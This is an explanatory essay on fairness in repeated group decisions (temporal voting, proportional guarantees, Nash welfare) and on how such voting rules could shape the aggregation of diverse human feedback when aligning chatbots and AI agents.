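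In simulations by Lackner and colleagues, 20 voters decided 20 issues. Among the cases where free-riding on one issue changed a voter's overall result, it made her worse off 17.2% of the time under sequential leximin, but only 3.7% under sequential Proportional Approval Voting. Lackner and colleagues call this risk considerable. But a 3.7% chance of harm is a weak deterrent, and sequential Proportional Approval Voting is similar to the proportional fair rule because it weights each voter by 1/(1 + her past wins). Disapproval from other members may do more to discourage lying in a small group where everybody knows each other's tastes.

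### Approval votes and long histories

Asking people for numerical utilities in every round is demanding. In *Perpetual Voting*, Lackner (2020) studies repeated decisions where voters only say which options they approve of. If three of five friends want French food every week and two want Indian, they should eat French 60% of the time. Lackner's Perpetual Nash rule, an adaptation of GREEDY, achieves this kind of proportionality when preferences stay the same.

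It fails two other tests. The first is that adding a decision on which everyone agrees should not affect the other decisions, since otherwise people could manipulate the results by putting easy items on the agenda. The second is that there should be a limit on how long any voter can go without getting her way.

Both failures can arise if three voters agree on the first 100 decisions and two of them then start voting together against the third. Each has a total utility of 100 at that point, so the pair can win about the next hundred decisions in a row before the third voter's choice gives the larger product. Without the unanimous decisions, she would have won the second contested one. Whether her long wait is unfair depends on whether agreeing with everyone else counts as getting your way. If utility is what matters, it does, because she enjoyed those 100 results as much as the others did.

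Lackner's Perpetual Consensus rule passes all three tests. Every voter's weight rises by 1 each round, and the voters who get their way lose a total of $n$ between them. A unanimous decision therefore leaves all weights unchanged, since each voter gains 1 and loses 1. The rule guarantees a limit on losing streaks, but the limit is loose, at about 115 rounds for a group of 20.

### Guarantees for groups over time

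More recent work on repeated approval voting, now often called temporal voting, examines what groups of voters can claim. In *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting*, Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues (2025) study extended justified representation (EJR), which works much like Base EJR. A group can claim its proportional share of the rounds in which its members agree on an option, rounded down, and at least one member must approve the outcome in at least that many rounds.

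A rule that lets each group claim its share of all the rounds, provided it agrees in at least that many, can be impossible to satisfy, though it may seem more natural. Suppose six voters face three rounds. In the first, every pair of voters has an option that only the two of them approve, and in the other two, everyone wants something different. Each pair is a third of the electorate, so it would be entitled to one of the three rounds. But at most 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 voters can ever get an option they approve, so some pair gets nothing.

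EJR is always achievable when all preferences are known in advance, but Elkind and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee it when preferences arrive round by round, even if the number of rounds is known. If the number of rounds is known, a rule can guarantee a weaker version that protects only groups that agree in every round.

Checking whether a sequence of decisions satisfies EJR is coNP-complete, even with only two candidates. The hard part is finding a group with a valid complaint. In one proof, for the weaker version, voters stand for points in a network, and a set of voters agrees in every round exactly when all its points are linked to one another. Finding a neglected group is then as hard as finding a large set of fully connected points, a classic hard problem. Checking becomes easy if options are added but never removed and voters never change their minds about them.

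In *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting*, Phillips, Elkind and colleagues (2025) define EJR+, which is stronger than EJR but easier to check. It lets a group complain even if its members all agree in only one round, as long as enough of them agree in others. An outcome that satisfies EJR+ always exists, and both finding one and checking one take polynomial time. To look for a complaint without searching through every possible group, we can start with one option in one round, gather everyone who approved it and has won few rounds, and count how many of them could have agreed in other rounds. But since EJR+ implies EJR, no rule can guarantee it round by round either.

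These guarantees can reduce the total number of times that voters get their way. In the split of 60 voters against 40 over ten issues, letting the majority win everything gives a total of 600, while a six-to-four split gives 520. The loss can be much larger when opinion is scattered. Suppose there are 100 voters and 100 rounds. Ten voters always agree, while each of the other 90 always has a favourite that nobody else approves. Letting the ten win every round gives a total of 1,000. EJR entitles each of the 90 to one round and the ten to the remaining ten rounds, for a total of 190.

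Hiring decisions are harder still, because a filled post is no longer available. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin (2025), in *Fairness in the Multi-Secretary Problem*, consider candidates who arrive one at a time and must be accepted or rejected immediately. If voters can say how much they like each candidate, no rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of what EJR requires. For example, suppose there are as many posts as voters, and the first candidates each appeal to a different voter. Rejecting one of them could leave the voter who likes that candidate with nothing, so the rule must accept them all. Candidates whom everyone values far more may then arrive after every post is filled.

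### When every option hurts somebody

A town may have to choose a festival site every month, when each site will bother some of its neighbours. Elkind, Neoh and Teh (2025), in *Not in My Backyard! Temporal Voting Over Public Chores*, study repeated choices like this, where residents say which projects they object to. Maximising Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, doesn't make sense here because it can favour larger losses. If two people each lose 3, the product is 9, but if each loses 1, it is only 1. Minimising the product of the losses doesn't work either, because it is zero whenever one person loses nothing, however much the others lose.

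Proportionality is also poorly defined for burdens, so the paper focuses on two other goals. Minimising total objections is easy, since the town can pick the least opposed project each time, and nobody gains by lying. But if 51 people always object to one site and 50 to another, the same 50 suffer every month. Minimising the burden on the worst-off person avoids this but gives people a reason to lie. It is also NP-complete, even with two projects to choose from and no more than two people objecting to either.

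Approximate solutions are less reassuring for burdens than for benefits. Suppose the best plan satisfies everyone in 95 rounds out of 100, and a quick method does so in only 50. The quick method achieves more than half of the possible satisfaction, but it leads to 50 bad rounds instead of 5, which is ten times the harm.

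## What would these standards ask of an AI system that decides for many people?

None of the three fairness papers studies language models. The 2019 paper on groups cites the use of algorithms in high-stakes decisions as a motive, and the 2017 paper on repeated decisions notes that its "players" can be one decision-maker's competing objectives. Other researchers, and later Conitzer, connected this work to systems such as chatbots, which have to serve many people who disagree about how such systems should behave.

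### How comparisons become a single score

Companies commonly adjust chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give every answer $y$ a score $r(y)$, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

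Training then shifts the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. When annotators disagree, the score combines their views in some way, even if nobody chose a voting rule.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that training a reward model resembles ranking answers by Borda score. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. In the idealised case where we know how the whole population would split on every pair of answers, and the model can give each answer any reward, it ranks answers exactly by their Borda scores. At the best fit, the average win rate that the rewards predict for an answer must equal its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. Since the predicted rate rises with the answer's own reward, a higher Borda score always means a higher reward.

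Borda scores depend on which alternatives are in the sample. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, so A wins. If the sample also includes a clumsier wording of B, which everyone ranks just below B, then B beats A for 40% of people and beats its paraphrase for everyone. B now averages 70% and A averages 60%, so B wins. Halpern and colleagues consider this a serious risk because language models produce many near-duplicates. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble others.

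When each question has only two possible answers, the majority's answer always scores higher. Suppose the voters in the earlier example, split 60 to 40 over ten issues, are annotators. A chatbot that always gives the top-scoring answer will side with the 60 every time, whereas maximum Nash welfare, applied across all ten questions, would give the 40 their way on four.

Developers usually penalise a chatbot during training for drifting from the original model, and a real chatbot's behaviour also depends on the size of this penalty. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\beta r(y)}$ and rescales the results, where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. A 60/40 split produces a gap of $\ln 1.5$ between the two answers' scores $r(y)$, so training multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by $1.5^\beta$. If the original model gave both answers equally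 often, the trained model would give the majority's answer 60% of the time with $\beta = 1$, matching the split, and over 98% of the time with $\beta = 10$.

### The case for choosing a voting rule

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that developers should decide openly how to combine conflicting feedback. (The second author is Rachel Freedman, not Rupert Freeman.) The twelve authors expect this to make AI systems fairer, reduce the chance of missing something important, and win broader acceptance. They don't recommend a single voting rule.

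One of their proposals is to have a jury rank the possible answers to each question. A voting rule would merge the rankings, and the merged ranking would train the reward model. Another is to learn how different kinds of people rate answers, then simulate a vote by a representative population, possibly when a user asks a question. The voters could also be ethical principles, much like the competing objectives in the 2017 paper.

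Conitzer and colleagues also question whether a chatbot should always give the same answer to a controversial question, since any one answer will leave out relevant considerations. Chatbots already choose their words with some randomness, and a voting rule could set the odds of each answer. Or a rule could select a few answers that together represent the voters, and the chatbot could list them. Representation also depends on whom developers ask, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing methods used to select citizens' assemblies or elect representatives.

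Peters, in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), objects that the jury proposal merges rankings separately for each question, so the same majority can win every time. If 60% of raters dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them, the merged rankings will always put answers without emojis first. A proportional rule would choose answers with emojis on about 40% of prompts, but it would have to track how well each rater's preferences had been met on other prompts. The criticism has less force against random choice or a list of answers, which can give the minority a chance of winning or a place on the list for every question.

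Peters suggests Phragmén's rule, a method from 1894 that favours voters who have been satisfied less often so far. He draws on *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023), a paper on achieving proportional representation across rounds. If 30% of voters share an approved option in every round, Phragmén's rule satisfies the group in at least 30% of the rounds. Different members may be satisfied each time, so this guarantee is weaker than the EJR standard, which no rule can guarantee when deciding round by round.

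### Building proportionality into AI systems

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to make a model's answers to each question match the spread of preferences in the population. If 40% of people like an answer best, the model should give it about 40% of the time. A rule called random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and gives her favourite answer, would achieve this exactly.

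Comparisons alone don't contain enough information to do this. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair of answers splits the population evenly. The same is true of a second population in which all six possible rankings are equally common. But B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of a third of the second.

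The method therefore uses an upper limit on the share of people who could have each answer as their favourite. If 70% of people prefer another answer over B, at most 30% can have B as their favourite. Kim and colleagues set each answer's probability in proportion to its limit. With two answers and a 60/40 split, this gives probabilities of 60% and 40%. In the three-answer example, every answer gets one third, which suits the second population but gives A's supporters in the first only two thirds of their share.

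They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's choice beat a random film 78% of the time, but some people's favourites had no chance of being chosen. The proportional method won only 60% of the time, but even the worst-served film received about 49% of its supporters' share. Results were mixed when they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B. On writing style, the worst-served group got 50% of its share, up from 38% under a standard method, and the model's win rate against its original version fell by less than one percentage point. On questions about favourite colours, the win rate fell from 86% to 62%, and the worst-served group still got only 9% of its share.

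This kind of proportionality counts only people's favourites, so it can miss compromises, as taking turns does.

Developers can also name the groups they want to protect, and these may overlap. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method that limits how far each named group's average utility can fall below what the best fixed mixture of answers would provide. In tests on people's coffee ratings and on ratings generated by language models, the method reduced this shortfall for every group evaluated. The data required grows slowly with the number of groups, but it increases about tenfold if the smallest group is one tenth the size. Covering every possible group, as the 2019 standard does, is therefore impractical with this method.

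In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) apply Nash welfare directly to writing a statement for a group. A language model represents each member, and a member's utility for a statement is the probability that her model would write it. The method lists the possible statements and finds the lottery over them that maximises the product of expected utilities. This lottery is in the core, defined here over shares of probability instead of shares of goods.

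Blair and Larson treat the choice of each token, a word or part of a word, as a public decision. But the utilities in this lottery multiply from one token to the next, whereas those in the 2017 model add up, so the guarantee comes from treating the complete statement as a single decision. Obtaining it also takes a lot of computation. They demonstrated it with three options at each of four steps, which makes 81 statements, and each further step triples that number. To choose a single statement without a lottery, they instead make the least satisfied member as well off as possible.

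Peters considers having several models vote on each token, and warns that losing early votes could change what a model votes for later. For example, a model instructed to add emojis may see hundreds of tokens without any, infer that emojis don't belong in the text, and stop voting for them.

In *Policy Aggregation*, a paper on AI agents that act over time, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) assume that each person has her own reward function. Watching someone act can't reveal the scale of her rewards or where zero lies, because neither affects which behaviour is best for her. Adding up different people's rewards is therefore arbitrary. Choosing by Nash welfare avoids the dependence on scale, but the choice still depends on where zero lies.

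Alamdari and colleagues instead give each policy, or plan of behaviour, a score for each person, which is the fraction of all possible policies that the person likes no better. Some policy always scores at least about 37% for everyone, and their algorithm looks for the policy whose lowest score is highest. In one simulation, an agent could inspect one of five warehouses at a time, and each of five people cared about a different warehouse. They rescaled each person's results to run from 0 to 1 and measured Nash welfare by the geometric mean, which was 0.54 under their rule and 0.05 when the agent maximised total reward. With ten people who cared about random sets of warehouses, the results were much closer, at 0.65 and 0.57.

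### What language models do when they allocate

Other researchers have tested how language models divide things when no fairness rule is built in. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign tasks, which counted as job opportunities, one at a time to 12 recipients played by smaller models of varying ability. The score multiplied efficiency, meaning successes relative to cost, by equality, measured as one minus the Gini coefficient. Like Nash welfare, this score rewards balance, but between efficiency and equality instead of between the utilities of different people.

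The best model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, scored 30.1, and GPT-5-High came last with 18.0. A simple rule that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest scored 36.5. Random assignment scored 27.6, better than 15 of the 20 models.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian tendency, favouring total output over equality. Their figures only partly support this. Every model distributed tasks less equally than random assignment did, but the most efficient model scored only 69 on the efficiency measure, compared with 122 for a simple rule that favoured the strongest recipients.

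In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) compared four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with people on small problems about dividing resources. People often chose the most equal outcome. The models rarely chose it unless it was also envy-free, though GPT-4o and Claude consistently preferred equality when given a list of allocations to choose from. Newer models may behave differently.

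Matching people's judgments could also conflict with the standards in Conitzer and Freeman's papers. In one of Hosseini and Khanna's examples, one person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25. In a perfectly equal outcome, each person gets a good they value at 35 and the third good is thrown away, so the product of their values is 1,225. Maximizing Nash welfare, which is that product, gives the first person goods worth 80 and the second a good worth 40, for a product of 3,200.

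### Do the standards fit?

Nash welfare depends on how much people care, but a comparison records only which answer they prefer. Halpern and colleagues describe one answer worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Taking one person from each half, the products are 4 and 3, so the first answer has higher Nash welfare. But each answer wins half the comparisons, just as if everyone were indifferent. With one comparison per person, no amount of data can show which answer has higher Nash welfare. Two per person can be enough under mild assumptions, and the time people take to choose may also help. Rules based on approval, such as Phragmén's, don't require measuring how much people care.

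A chatbot may have far more users than questions to settle, and Prop1 is weakest in that case. Guarantees for groups are more useful then, but they require a record of which judgments came from the same person, and each annotator sees only a few prompts.

Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, proves that a sample of opinions on individual yes-or-no issues can be enough to nearly maximise average agreement across a whole population. The sample must grow with the complexity of the system's possible behaviours, but not with the number of people. However, if the opinions aren't linked by person, we can't tell whether the same people keep losing. Suppose every question splits 60/40. The sample would look the same whether the majority is a fresh mix of people each time or always the same 60%. In the first case, majority rule satisfies everyone on about six questions in ten, and giving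 the minority side four of the ten would lower this to about 5.2. In the second, majority rule gives the other 40% nothing.

A chatbot must also answer questions that nobody has judged. Halpern and colleagues report that a reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features can misrank two answers even when every annotator agrees on their order, because the same weights must also fit all the other comparisons. Proportionality could be lost in the same way. One alternative is to learn a separate model of each person, use it to predict that person's vote on new questions, and combine the predicted votes. Chandak and colleagues tried this with people's judgments about what a self-driving car should do in a crash. Proportional rules reflected several perspectives, while Borda-style voting and a single model trained on everyone's answers mostly followed the majority. Peters calls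 this evidence preliminary.

Some questions shouldn't be answered in proportion to how many people support each answer. If 40% of annotators are wrong about the safe dose of a drug, a chatbot shouldn't give the wrong dose 40% of the time. Voting may still be useful for such questions, as Conitzer and colleagues cite research suggesting that it can make a group more accurate about facts. But annotators' choices mix judgments of accuracy with matters of taste, and Peters leaves open what proportionality should mean when the two are combined. Developers could apply proportionality only to taste and values and set safety limits separately, though people would also disagree about which questions belong in each category.

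Annotators may also misreport their views, as players can under the proportional fair rule. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two annotators rate an answer 6 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. The third can report 0 instead, which lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to her own view. Using the median would remove this incentive, but a consistent majority would then control every rating. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a rule that gives people no reason to lie. This rule protects minorities on average but ignores compromises.

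Personalised answers could remove much of the conflict. If emojis affect only the person reading them, a chatbot can include them for the 40% and leave them out for the 60%, and there is no longer a public decision to make. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views. Personalisation also can't help when people have to share the result, such as a group statement or a schedule of warehouse inspections. Conitzer and colleagues compare building separate AI systems to a dinner party that splits between restaurants. They note that a national government may need one system for everybody, and that separate systems with different goals could conflict.
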